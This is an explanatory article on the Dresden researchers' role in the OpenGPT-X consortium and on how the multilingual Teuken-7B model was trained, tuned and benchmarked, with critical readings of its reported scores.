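# ScaDS.AI Dresden/Leipzig and large language models: OpenGPT-X, Teuken-7B and open German training data

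## What are ScaDS.AI and OpenGPT-X, and what did the Dresden researchers do?

ScaDS.AI Dresden/Leipzig is a German research centre for artificial intelligence and data science run by TU Dresden and Leipzig University. OpenGPT-X was a consortium of ten German partners, including TU Dresden, that used federal money to build language models for Europe from 2022 to 2025. In November 2024 the consortium released Teuken-7B, a model for all 24 official languages of the European Union. Staff in Dresden did much of the testing, while the training ran on a supercomputer at Jülich. Other researchers at the centre later helped build the German Commons, a large collection of openly licensed German text.

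### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It generates text by repeatedly making a prediction and adding it to the text so far. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A neural network is a very long calculation, and its parameters, or weights, are the numbers in it that training can change. The "7B" in Teuken-7B refers to its seven billion parameters.

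A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens, and a given tokenizer usually suits some languages better than others. The common measure of this is fertility, which *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training* (Ali, Fromm and colleagues, 2023) calculates as the number of tokens divided by the number of words. If a tokenizer splits the German word *Krankenversicherung* (health insurance) into *Kranken*, *versicher* and *ung*, its fertility on that word is 3. Every extra token requires extra computing, so high fertility makes training more expensive and answers slower. It also uses up more of the context window, the limited number of tokens that a model can take in at once.

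Pre-training comes first and takes most of the computation. The network processes trillions of tokens, and at each position it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pre-training thus minimises the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it. The resulting base model continues text well but follows requests poorly, and may well continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

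Developers deal with this through instruction tuning, in which they train the base model further on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers. The result is an instruction-tuned model. In *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning*, Weber, Thellmann and colleagues (2024) call instruction tuning crucial for complex requests that run over several turns of a conversation.

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. TU Dresden's *OpenGPT-X team publishes its European LLM Leaderboard* (2024) briefly describes the five English benchmarks that OpenGPT-X used. ARC and GSM8K cover general education and mathematics, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick a plausible continuation, TruthfulQA tests whether its answers are truthful, and MMLU covers a wide range of subjects. The consortium had these benchmarks machine-translated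 into 20 other EU languages and published the translations as the EU20 benchmarks.

The word "open" is also ambiguous. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, even if its makers release nothing else. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code. Press releases tend to call both "open source".

### ScaDS.AI, ZIH and CIDS

ScaDS.AI stands for Center for Scalable Data Analytics and Artificial Intelligence. The centre began in 2014 as ScaDS Dresden/Leipzig, a national centre for big data research, and later expanded into AI. Its *History* web page dates the expansion to 2018, while Leipzig University (2025) dates it to 2019.

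ScaDS.AI relied on fixed-term project grants until 2022. An international panel evaluated Germany's university-based AI centres in 2021, and from 1 July 2022 the federal research ministry and the states concerned made the funding of five of them permanent, including ScaDS.AI. TU Dresden's *Eins von fünf* ("One of five", 2022) puts the funding at up to 100 million euros a year for the five centres together. The other four are in Berlin, Munich, Tübingen and the Rhine-Ruhr region, where the centre is now called the Lamarr Institute. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) is the sixth national AI competence centre. Three of the six, ScaDS.AI, Lamarr and DFKI, are listed as affiliations on the Teuken-7B paper, so the model was in part a joint product of the national network.

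ScaDS.AI is much larger than its part in OpenGPT-X. It includes ten research institutions outside the universities and, according to TU Dresden's *ScaDS.AI Dresden/Leipzig*, more than 180 people. Only a handful of them worked on the consortium's models, all in Dresden. None of the consortium's papers on tokenizers, instruction tuning, data, evaluation or Teuken-7B lists a Leipzig University affiliation. On 1 October 2025, the Leipzig half became part of a new central institution of Leipzig University, with Gerik Scheuermann and Jens Meiler succeeding co-founder Erhard Rahm as its heads.

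The Dresden half is harder to define because it belongs to a larger organisation that was still being set up while the project ran. TU Dresden founded the Center for Interdisciplinary Digital Sciences (CIDS) in 2021 and made its computing centre, ZIH, part of it. The Dresden site of ScaDS.AI was due to join as a department in 2024, according to TU Dresden's *Ceremonial Kick-off for CIDS General Assembly* (2023). ZIH and ScaDS.AI are now two of eight departments in CIDS, which has more than 500 staff, according to TU Dresden's *Welcome to CIDS*.

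ZIH runs the university's IT services and supercomputers, and is one of nine national centres for high-performance computing. ScaDS.AI does its AI research on ZIH's machines. The two also share staff. When OpenGPT-X began, René Jäkel was both a research associate at ZIH and managing director of ScaDS.AI.

This explains why the credits change over time. TU Dresden's *Start of the European AI language model project Open GPT-X* (January 2022) named only ZIH as a participant. By July 2024 the university credited ScaDS.AI and ZIH jointly. Its release announcement, *Multilingual and open source* (November 2024), listed the partner as TU Dresden "with the two CIDS departments ZIH and ScaDS.AI". The same small group did the work throughout. "TU Dresden" is the safest credit for most of it, and any finer division between the two departments depends partly on when the text was written.

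### The OpenGPT-X consortium

OpenGPT-X ran from 1 January 2022 to 31 March 2025. ScaDS.AI's project page gives November 2021 to October 2024, but TU Dresden, Fraunhofer and the Jülich researchers all give the later end date. The federal economics ministry paid about 14 million euros, compared with the roughly 15 million announced at launch. ScaDS.AI's permanent funding is separate and comes from the research ministry and the state of Saxony.

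It probably did not cover the whole cost either. Penke, John and colleagues (2025) write in *Training LLMs on HPC Systems* that the project team applied every year for time on the Jülich supercomputer in a competitive, peer-reviewed call. In the Teuken-7B paper, the consortium thanks the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, which awards that time, for "funding this project by providing computing time".

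Two institutes of the Fraunhofer Society, Germany's large organisation for applied research, led the consortium: IAIS, for intelligent analysis and information systems, and IIS, for integrated circuits. The plan of January 2022 gave each partner a job:

- Fraunhofer IAIS was to develop the models with DFKI and the AI company Aleph Alpha.
- TU Dresden and Forschungszentrum Jülich, a national research centre, were to supply the computing and work on the performance of models and hardware.
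- The cloud company IONOS was to connect the results to Gaia-X.
- ControlExpert, which handles motor insurance claims, and the public broadcaster WDR were to build trial applications and contribute data from their fields.
- The German AI Association (KI Bundesverband) was to handle communication.

Alexander Thamm GmbH was listed among the model developers in 2022 but is not on TU Dresden's 2024 list of ten partners.

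Gaia-X, the programme behind the grant, is a European project that lets organisations share data under defined conditions while keeping control of it, rather than handing it to a single cloud provider. The ministry's funding line was for Gaia-X applications, and officially OpenGPT-X was to supply the language services. At the release, Franziska Brantner, then parliamentary state secretary at the ministry, called Teuken-7B "based on Gaia-X" and credited the Gaia-X standards with making it safe for sensitive company data. That seems to give Gaia-X too much credit, since anyone can download the model from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without using a Gaia-X service. A firm that runs the model on its own machines keeps its data in-house with or without Gaia-X. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Multilingual and Open Source* also makes this simpler argument for the model's data security.

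The larger aim was digital sovereignty, meaning that German and European companies should be able to use and control a key technology without depending on foreign suppliers. The consortium formed after OpenAI surprised the field in 2020 with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. Customers could use GPT-3 only through an interface, and TU Dresden complained when the project launched that such models guaranteed neither data protection nor the integration of European languages. Nicolas Flores-Herr of Fraunhofer IAIS, who headed the project, called a European model "imperative" for sovereignty and market independence. In *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family*, Brandizzi, Abdelwahab and colleagues (2024) described the goal as an open, unrestricted, high-performance model covering all major European languages.

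ChatGPT appeared during the project's first year and changed what people expected of a language model. The consortium also aimed for larger models than it released. ScaDS.AI's project page, *OpenGPT-X*, lists as possible future models several with 7 billion parameters, the size of Teuken-7B, one with 13 billion and one with 30 billion.

### Who did what

The final models were trained at Jülich, on the Booster module of the JUWELS supercomputer, according to *Training LLMs on HPC Systems*. In *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct*, Ali, Fromm and colleagues (2024) report 812,321 GPU hours. A GPU hour is one hour of running a GPU, the kind of chip that does the heavy arithmetic. They thank Jülich for the computing time on JUWELS and ZIH for its facilities for "automatic evaluation computations". The training set-up also included the Dresden clusters Taurus and Alpha Centauri. Engineers merged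 the configuration files for Jülich and Dresden so that users could move a training job from one site to the other, and administrators at both sites built a fast link for transferring large datasets.

Dresden contributed computing resources to the data work, but no authors. Brandizzi and colleagues all work at Fraunhofer or DFKI, and they thank TU Dresden's high-performance computing centre, Jülich and IONOS for the resources.

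**Efficiency.** A model of this size trains on hundreds of GPUs at once. Engineers can give each GPU a full copy of the model and a different batch of text, spread the layers of one copy over several GPUs, split the calculations inside a layer, or combine all three. A poor choice leaves some GPUs idle while others finish their work. TU Dresden states that it examined GPU use and various strategies of this kind, and Jäkel had announced at the launch that ZIH would look into parallel efficiency and energy consumption. Less evidence is available for this work than for the testing. The consortium's detailed public report on the subject, by Penke and colleagues, has five authors, all from Jülich, and its measurements come from a Jülich machine.

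Dresden's role is clearest in evaluation. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues, 2024), the consortium's main paper on testing, compares 40 models in 21 languages. Three of its eleven authors are from TU Dresden, including the first author, Klaudia Thellmann, and Bernhard Stadler, who are among the four who contributed equally. The runs took about 45,000 GPU hours, roughly an eighteenth of what training Teuken-7B took, on Alpha Centauri in Dresden and on machines at Jülich. TU Dresden also committed to running the evaluation jobs for the consortium's public leaderboard on its own cluster. It is fair to say that Dresden led this work, though not alone, since seven of the paper's eleven authors are from Fraunhofer IAIS.

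The table shows the affiliations of the five most involved Dresden researchers, as printed on four of the consortium's papers. It also shows whether TU Dresden lists them as ScaDS.AI staff. A dash means the person is not an author.

| | Tokenizers: Ali and colleagues, 2023 | Instruction tuning: Weber and colleagues, 2024 | Evaluation: Thellmann and colleagues, 2024 | Teuken-7B: Ali and colleagues, 2024 | On ScaDS.AI staff list |
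|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaudia Thellmann | TU Dresden | TU Dresden | TU Dresden | TU Dresden and ScaDS.AI | yes |
| René Jäkel | – | – | TU Dresden | TU Dresden | yes |
| Lena Jurkschat | TU Dresden | – | – | TU Dresden | yes |
| Lalith Manjunath | – | – | – | TU Dresden | no |
| Bernhard Stadler | – | – | TU Dresden | – | yes |

A sixth Dresden name, Jens Lehmann, appears on the instruction-tuning study, also under TU Dresden.

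Thellmann is the only one of the Teuken-7B paper's 41 authors with a printed ScaDS.AI affiliation, and is one of the five main authors, who are listed first and contributed equally. The printed affiliations probably understate the centre's part, because ScaDS.AI lists Jäkel as its lead on OpenGPT-X and Manjunath, Thellmann and Jurkschat as the team. Still, at most four of the 41 authors were from Dresden, compared with 23 from Fraunhofer IAIS.

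## How was Teuken-7B built?

The consortium collected and filtered text, built a tokenizer for 24 languages, trained a base model and then tuned it to follow requests. It did the training and tuning twice. Version 0.4, released in November 2024, was pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens, and version 0.6, which followed in 2025, on 6 trillion. The Teuken-7B paper, which Ali and colleagues published in the proceedings of the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in October 2025, mostly describes version 0.6.

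### Collecting and filtering the text

Most of the text came from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies a large part of the public web and gives the copies away. Brandizzi and colleagues processed 60 of these copies, dating from October 2014 to 2023. Together they held 173 billion documents, or about 703 terabytes of raw data.

An open-source program called Ungoliant detected the language of each document and flagged signs of poor quality. The team then deleted every document that met any of these conditions:

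- It had fewer than five lines.
- More than half of its characters were not letters.
- At least half of its lines were shorter than 100 characters.
- More than half of the lines in its first or last fifth were that short, which is typical of menus and page footers.
- It looked too much like adult content. A small language model trained on adult websites scored how predictable it found each document, and the team removed the most predictable ones.

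The rules are crude and must have removed a lot of good text with short lines, such as dialogue and recipes, but anyone can see why a document was removed. Brandizzi and colleagues recommend such rules over having a language model judge quality, because it is hard to inspect how a model rates quality, and running one over a whole web crawl takes a lot of computation. On average across the languages, filtering removed 96.94% of documents.

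The team then removed duplicates using MinHash, which gives each document a short fingerprint so that similar documents get similar fingerprints. This step removed 31.5% of the remaining English documents and 67.1% of the Bulgarian ones, with the other languages in between. It took about 221,000 of the 274,000 processor hours that the web pipeline used. The team compared documents only within one snapshot and one language at a time, so a page that Common Crawl copied in several years could remain in the data several times. The English text was too large to compare all at once, and other researchers had found that doing so brought no measurable benefit.

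The training data also included 75 curated datasets, covering Wikipedia, books, scientific articles, legislation, source code and other material. These needed much less cleaning than the web text, and filtering removed about 5% of a typical dataset.

Ali and colleagues then sampled from this collection, taking less of the English text and more of everything else. They added two filtered English web datasets from other groups, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. The table gives their token counts for the first 4 trillion tokens of training.

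| Language | Tokens (billions) | Share of all tokens | Part from curated sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,667 | 41.67% | 13% |
| French | 364 | 9.11% | 8% |
| German | 349 | 8.73% | 11% |
| Croatian | 15.3 | 0.38% | almost all |
| Maltese | 3.5 | 0.09% | almost all |
| Irish | 0.5 | 0.01% | 86% |

English made up 45.8% of the 6 trillion training tokens, according to Ali and colleagues' own totals. The 41.7% they report for the whole run is its share of the first 4 trillion. The overall share is higher because more than half of the later text was English. Web text made up about 80% of the first 4 trillion tokens and at most 83% of all 6 trillion. Ali and colleagues give 86.79% because they divided the curated tokens of the first 4 trillion by the total for all 6 trillion. The "around 60% non-English data" in their abstract includes source code. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Teuken Model Card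 and multilingual benchmarks* gives a clearer breakdown of about 50% other European languages and 40% English, with code making up the rest.

Teuken-7B's training data covers all 24 official EU languages but contains very little text in the smallest ones. The model trained on about 3,000 times as much English as Irish. Sixty snapshots of the web yielded only about 1 million tokens of Croatian, compared with 1.2 billion of Slovenian, which has fewer speakers. A fault in the pipeline is probably the cause, since there is no shortage of Croatian web pages. Brandizzi and colleagues report that language detection had trouble telling Croatian from Serbo-Croatian in the curated data, and that filtering removed an unusually large share of the Croatian text.

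### The tokenizer

Fertility is the number of tokens divided by the number of words, or F = T/W. The German sentence *Die Krankenversicherung zahlt heute* ("the health insurance pays today") has four words, so W = 4. If a tokenizer splits *Krankenversicherung* into three pieces and leaves the other words whole, then T = 6 and F = 1.5. A tokenizer made for English might split it into seven pieces, giving T = 10 and F = 2.5. Teuken-7B can process 4,096 tokens at once, which would be about 2,730 words at a fertility of 1.5 and 1,640 at 2.5.

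Tokenizers differ in this way because developers derive them from text. In byte-pair encoding, a common method, a program starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. If the text is mostly English, the vocabulary fills up with pieces of English words.

In their earlier tokenizer study, Ali and colleagues measured how much this matters. They built 24 tokenizers, half from English text and half from equal amounts of English, German, French, Italian and Spanish web text plus some curated text. The tokenizers also differed in method, software library and vocabulary size, which ranged from 33,000 to 100,000 tokens. The team trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on each tokenizer, with otherwise identical settings. Two more models used the tokenizer of GPT-2, an older English model from OpenAI. Training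 all 26 models took about 59,000 GPU hours.

The study estimates the cost of one training step as

C = 96·B·s·l·h²·(1 + s/(6h) + V/(16·l·h)),

where B is the number of text sequences in the step, s their length in tokens, l the number of layers, h the width of the network and V the vocabulary size. Dividing C by B·s gives the cost per token, and multiplying that by F gives the cost per word. A bigger vocabulary therefore raises the cost of each token but usually lowers the number of tokens. Beyond 50,000 tokens, the first effect outweighed the second in every case the team tried.

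The study's best-known result is that an English-centred tokenizer can raise training costs by up to 68%. That figure comes from the formula and applies to German documents. The English tokenizer had a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the multilingual one had 50,000, so a little of the gap is due to vocabulary size. The calculation is also for a fixed set of documents, whereas OpenGPT-X budgeted in tokens. Low fertility therefore let it train Teuken-7B on more text for the same money.

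The evidence on quality is weaker. Ali and colleagues describe a "severe" loss of performance when a multilingual model uses an English tokenizer, but they trained only one such model, using GPT-2's tokenizer. Its average accuracy was 39.4%, compared with 41.4% for the best multilingual tokenizer. Accuracy varied far more on single tasks. On sorting German news articles by topic, it ranged from 15% with the worst tokenizer to 43% with the best. The team trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be chance. Low fertility did not guarantee good results, and they conclude that it is probably necessary but not sufficient.

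For Teuken-7B, the consortium built a new tokenizer from an equal number of documents in each of the 24 languages. Ali and colleagues compared it with widely used tokenizers on 2,000 sentences available in all 24. Its fertility, the average number of tokens per word, was similar or lower in 19 of the languages, with the clearest gains in those with long or heavily inflected words, such as Finnish, Hungarian and German. Using equal numbers of documents means Irish and Maltese take less computation to process, though it can't make up for the lack of training text in those languages.

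### Architecture and trial runs

Teuken-7B is a 32-layer transformer that represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, then a second step processes each token separately. The layers hold about 6.4 billion parameters, calculated from the published dimensions. Most of the remaining parameters are in the table that turns each token in the vocabulary into its list of numbers.

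The team chose the details partly through ablations, which are trial runs that change one design choice at a time. It ran them on a model with 2.6 billion parameters and compared the results on three English tests. Some runs ended early because of errors or lack of computing time, so the results are only a rough guide.

The consortium made one design choice despite lower scores in a trial. Attention normally stores a separate set of intermediate results for each of its 32 "heads". The consortium had the heads share two sets, which cuts the memory needed for these results to a sixteenth and makes the finished model run faster. In the trial, accuracy on one of the tests, predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.3% to 45.9%.

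The team was more cautious about the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. A rate that is too low wastes computing time, and one that is too high can make training unstable and cause it to fail. Quadrupling the rate improved all three scores by 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points, and a newer optimisation procedure called Adan did about as well. The consortium used neither and instead copied the learning rate of Meta's Llama 2. Ali and colleagues explain that "our inexperience at training at this scale" made them worry that the model would fail to converge.

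This was probably the right decision, even if it reduced performance somewhat. A setting that works when training a small model on about 50 billion tokens can still fail when training a larger one on trillions, and the project had to compete every year for time on the Jülich supercomputer.

### Pre-training

The consortium originally planned to train the model on 3 trillion tokens. By the rule it used for its trial runs, the best model for a fixed computing budget is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 140 billion for a model of this size. Developers train on far more than that because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to use than a larger one of the same quality.

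After 2.85 trillion tokens, the team split the training run in two. One copy of the model continued on the original mixture, while the other trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English web pages selected for their educational value. At 3 trillion tokens, the second copy scored 3% higher on average across languages and benchmarks. The gain extended beyond English, even though all of the new text was in English. This suggests that much of what a model learns in one language carries over to others, which could help languages with little text of their own. However, this is only one comparison, and the tests include translated school science questions, which educational pages are especially likely to help with.

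The consortium then decided to double the training to 6 trillion tokens, citing Llama 3, which Meta had trained on 15 trillion. By then the learning rate had fallen close to its planned minimum, so the team tried raising it back to its original peak, raising it to a quarter of the peak, and letting it keep falling to 5% of the peak. The team adopted the last option, which gave the lowest error. However, the comparison covered only about 130 billion tokens, and short tests tend to favour a low rate, because raising the rate makes a model worse at first and any benefit comes later.

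After 4 trillion tokens, the team changed the English text again, replacing FineWeb-Edu with DCLM. For the last 2 trillion, it also added a stronger filter for adult content, because the model still produced more toxic text than the team wanted.

Training used between 32 and 1,024 GPUs at a time. The team split each copy of the model across four GPUs, so the largest runs had 256 copies processing different text. Hardware failures became more common with more than 64 GPUs, often because a network port restarted. The team saved the model regularly and wrote scripts that resubmitted the job after a crash.

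In the paper, the total of 812,321 GPU hours appears as "812.321". The point must be a German thousands separator, as a quick calculation confirms. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ operations.

An Nvidia A100, the GPU at Jülich, can perform at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations of this kind per second. Over 812,321 hours, that comes to 9.1 × 10²³ operations, so the training used about 28% of the theoretical peak. Including the arithmetic for attention between tokens would raise this to about 32%. Both figures are plausible for a long run on a shared machine. A total of 812 hours would have required a chip hundreds of times faster than an A100. The training would have taken 33 days on 1,024 GPUs running without a break.

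### Instruction tuning

Before tuning Teuken-7B, the consortium studied whether a multilingual model needs instructions in all its languages or can learn to follow requests from instructions in just one. Weber and colleagues used two base models, a 7-billion-parameter model for the 24 EU languages and Mistral's larger Mixtral-8x7B. They tuned both on examples in English, German, French, Italian or Spanish alone, and on mixtures of these languages. One set had 1,030 examples per language, written or selected by people. The other had about 64,000 per language, with answers generated by ChatGPT. OpenAI's GPT-4 then graded the models' answers to 80 two-part tasks in each language on a scale from 1 to 10.

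Tuning on the same examples in all five languages gave better results across languages than tuning on one. The largest difference, 9.9%, was with the model tuned only on Italian. This overstates the effect of language, because the five-language set also had five times as many examples. When the team kept the total number of examples the same, the advantage was consistent for Mixtral but not for the smaller model. Tuning on English alone also worked well for the smaller model, probably because English made up about 42% of its pre-training text.

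GPT-4 was also an unreliable judge. Its judgments of German answers matched those of human graders 39% of the time in the first turn, though the humans agreed with each other only 56% of the time. The humans preferred the five-language model to the German-only one in 62.8% of cases, which supports the main result.

*Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (2024), an outside study from the month before, tuned 12 models on one language each and found that every one of them could follow instructions in the other languages to some degree. This is compatible with the result above, because tuning on one language can be enough to produce a working model even if adding more languages usually improves it.

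Weber and colleagues also tested the idea that a few good examples are enough because tuning mainly teaches a model a style of answering. The smaller model did much better with the large set, so the idea did not hold for that model. Even when the sets were the same size, the generated examples gave better results than the curated ones.

For version 0.4, the consortium used 210,176 examples, according to OpenGPT-X's *Model Card for Teuken-7B-instruct-commercial-v0.4*. English and German made up three quarters of them, and 20 other languages had about 1,900 to 3,800 each. Croatian and Latvian had none. Most of the German examples were machine translations from English.

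Version 0.6 went through two stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning, works like pre-training, except that only the tokens of the answer count towards the error. The sizes that Ali and colleagues list add up to about 204,000 examples. Many were synthetic, meaning that a language model wrote new requests, made some harder and then answered them. Another 113 examples, written by hand and repeated ten times, taught the model facts about itself. The team used Mixtral-8x22B, a larger relative of the model in the earlier study, to translate examples into German, French and Italian.

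The second stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other. For a request x with better answer y⁺ and worse answer y⁻, training minimises

−log σ( β·[ log (p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)) − log (p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x)) ] ).

Here p is the probability under the model being trained, p₀ is the probability under the model before this stage, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The error falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. The constant β, which the team set to 0.1, controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. The consortium used about 22,000 pairs.

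| | Version 0.4 | Version 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training tokens | 4 trillion | 6 trillion |
| Lowest learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Supervised examples | 210,176 | about 204,000 |
| Languages of those examples | 22 | English and German |
| Preference optimisation | none listed | about 22,000 pairs in English, German, French and Italian |

The architecture stayed the same, and version 0.4 appears to be an earlier stage of the same training run. The supervised examples for version 0.6 cover 20 fewer languages than before, which is surprising because Ali and colleagues say that the multilingual study inspired their choice of tuning data. French and Italian appear only in the preference pairs, and most of the 24 languages do not appear at all.

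The new tuning data also include examples from ARC and HellaSwag, two of the benchmarks the consortium uses to test its models. These examples presumably come from the benchmarks' training sets, which are commonly and legitimately used this way. But using them also trains version 0.6 on the format of those tests, so a higher score on them is not purely a sign of a better model.

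## How well does Teuken-7B perform, and how was that measured?

In the consortium's tests, the instruction-tuned Teuken-7B was about level with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B across 21 EU languages. It did better in the smaller languages and worse in the most widely spoken ones, and it was weak in specialist knowledge, mathematics and programming. Almost all the evidence comes from the consortium, which also had to create most of the tests.

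### The EU20 benchmarks

Few tests exist in the same form in many European languages, and writing new ones by hand for each language is slow and expensive. Thellmann and colleagues therefore used the translation service DeepL to produce the EU20 benchmarks. The five tests work like this:

- ARC asks multiple-choice science questions at school level.
- HellaSwag describes the start of an everyday scene and offers four continuations, only one of which makes sense.
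- TruthfulQA asks questions that invite a popular misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot.
- MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and history.
- GSM8K sets school arithmetic problems in words, which take several steps to solve.

In most of the multiple-choice tests, the software calculates the probability the model gives each option and counts the most probable one as its choice, so the model does not write an answer. Each question follows solved examples, 25 for ARC, 10 for HellaSwag and 5 for MMLU. Guessing would give about 25%. In TruthfulQA, several of the listed answers can be true, and the usual score is the share of probability the model gives to the true ones, so even a weak model can get 40 or 50%. For GSM8K, the model writes out a solution and the software checks the final number.

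Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two best of the 40 models, averaged 79% in English, 71% in German and 65% in Lithuanian. Models generally did worse in languages with less text on the web, but related languages seem to help. Llama scored 75% in Swedish and 70% in Polish, although Common Crawl contains more Polish text than Swedish.

OpenGPT-X has published results of this kind on its *European LLM Leaderboard* since July 2024. The leaderboard leaves out Irish, Maltese and Croatian, presumably because DeepL did not offer them at the time. Irish and Maltese also have the least text in Teuken-7B's training data, so the model is probably weakest in two languages that the leaderboard does not test.

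### What translation does to a test

DeepL left some answer options in English and others blank. The team looked for such faults with a program that estimates translation quality from 0 to 1, and examined items that scored below 0.5. The highest error rates it found were 2.3% for HellaSwag in Italian, 2.1% for MMLU in Portuguese and 1.8% for ARC in Estonian. These rates exclude any subtler mistakes in items that scored higher.

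Some tests no longer measure what they should once they are translated. In WinoGrande, another common English test, a model must work out which of two things a sentence refers to. Suppose a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because something is too large. In French, "large" would be *grand* for the trophy and *grande* for the suitcase, so the form of the adjective reveals the answer. Thellmann and colleagues discuss this problem, and WinoGrande is not among their five tests.

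They also did not adapt the questions to other countries. MMLU includes American law and history, so a model's score in Greek partly reflects how much it knows about the United States.

An older collection, OKAPI, contains ChatGPT translations of four of the five tests. Thellmann and colleagues ran models on both the DeepL and OKAPI versions of the same questions in ten languages. The models answered 38.1% correctly in both versions and 39.3% wrongly in both. For the remaining 22.6%, the result depended on the translation. The models were right only in the DeepL version for 11.8% and only in the OKAPI version for 10.8%, according to the paper's table (its text swaps the two). Much of this difference cancels out in an average, but results on single questions are quite noisy.

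### Do the scores match what people prefer?

The team checked its tests against Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The team used about 1.8 million votes to calculate a rating for each model in each language. It then correlated the ratings of 17 models with their test scores using Pearson's r, which is 1 if the two rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

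The average of all five tests correlated with human preferences at r = .895 in Polish, .775 in German and .570 in Czech, compared with .716 for the English originals. Translation therefore does not seem to have made the tests much worse as a guide to human preferences, at least in the larger languages. But with only 17 models, the estimates are imprecise, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about .47 to .92 for German and from .12 to .83 for Czech. Thirteen of the 20 translated languages had too few votes to calculate a correlation.

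TruthfulQA scores correlated much more weakly with the human votes than scores on the other tests did. The correlation was .343 in German and .360 in French, and neither was statistically significant. The published p-value for German is .09, which fits a one-sided test, which only looks for a positive relationship. A two-sided test would give about .18. The human votes therefore provide little support for TruthfulQA, but this doesn't make it useless, since people may well vote for a pleasant answer over a true one.

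All of these correlations are also limited by the range of model sizes, since the 17 models could have anything up to 100 billion parameters. A test that separates large models from small ones may still be poor at ranking Teuken-7B against other small models.

### Teuken-7B's scores

In the Teuken-7B paper, Ali and colleagues compared version 0.6 with seven other instruction-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters. They used all five tests except GSM8K. The table shows the four highest-scoring instruction-tuned models, with Teuken's base model for comparison. Salamandra is a model built in Spain for 35 languages. All figures are percentages, and the first five columns are averages over 21 languages.

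| | All four tests | ARC | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Six widely spoken languages | Other 15 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teuken-7B | 57.0 | 59.0 | 66.3 | 57.3 | 45.4 | 59.8 | 55.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 56.3 | 57.9 | 53.2 | 57.6 | 62.3 | 53.8 |
| Salamandra-7B | 54.3 | 59.5 | 63.7 | 48.2 | 45.9 | 56.5 | 53.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.7 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 49.2 |
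| Teuken-7B base model | 52.0 | 55.8 | 61.9 | 44.9 | 45.3 | 54.1 | 51.1 |

Teuken-7B had the highest overall average, 0.7 points ahead of Llama. I­t owes that lead to TruthfulQA. Without it, the averages are

Teuken-7B: (59.0 + 66.3 + 45.4) / 3 = 56.9

Llama 3.1 8B: (56.3 + 57.9 + 57.6) / 3 = 57.3

and Llama comes first. TruthfulQA also accounts for about 60% of what Teuken gained from instruction tuning. Its score rose by 12.4 points, compared with 3.2 on ARC, 4.4 on HellaSwag and 0.1 on MMLU. Bloomz-7B1, an older model that came last or next to last on every other test, still managed 46.1% on TruthfulQA, which is more than Teuken's base model.

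Including GSM8K would probably have put Llama ahead as well. Thellmann and colleagues' results imply a score of about 56% for Llama 3.1 8B on that test. Teuken would have needed about 53% to tie with Llama over all five tests, which seems unlikely because its developers describe it as weak in mathematics.

Leaving out MMLU instead would favour Teuken, widening its lead to 5 points. The 0.7-point gap is also small, since Thellmann and colleagues saw ARC and MMLU scores change by up to 1 point depending on the version of the testing software. It is fairer to describe the two models as about level than to call either one the winner.

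Llama leads Teuken by 2.5 points in the six widely spoken languages (English, German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese), which are also the only EU languages that Meta officially supports in Llama 3.1. Mistral is ahead of Teuken in these languages too. In the other 15 languages, Teuken leads Llama by 2.1 points.

Teuken keeps this second lead when TruthfulQA is excluded, averaging 55.1% in the 15 languages, compared with 54.9% for Salamandra and 54.1% for Llama. The margins are thin, but one would hope for such a lead from a model trained on all the official EU languages. Teuken's scores also fall by 3.9 points from the first group of languages to the second, compared with 8.5 for Llama and 12.1 for Mistral. These results are the paper's best argument for using Teuken in languages such as Estonian or Slovak.

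Teuken's clearest weakness in the table is its 12-point deficit on MMLU, which tests knowledge. Llama scores higher even in the 15 smaller languages, with 55.4% to Teuken's 44.3%. Thellmann and colleagues suggest that factual knowledge passes between languages more easily than the everyday reasoning that HellaSwag tests. If so, a model can learn a fact from English text and use it in Finnish, and Llama's much longer training would be a big advantage.

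In the abstract of the paper's 2024 version, Ali and colleagues listed MMLU among the tests on which the model performed competitively. They left it out of the later abstract but still mention it in the conclusion as one of the model's strengths.

### The models left out of the comparison

Ali and colleagues say they excluded distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate a larger one's predictions, to keep the setting comparable. That is reasonable for judging how well a team can do when it trains a model from scratch. It is less helpful to a company choosing a model, which has no reason to care how a competing model was trained.

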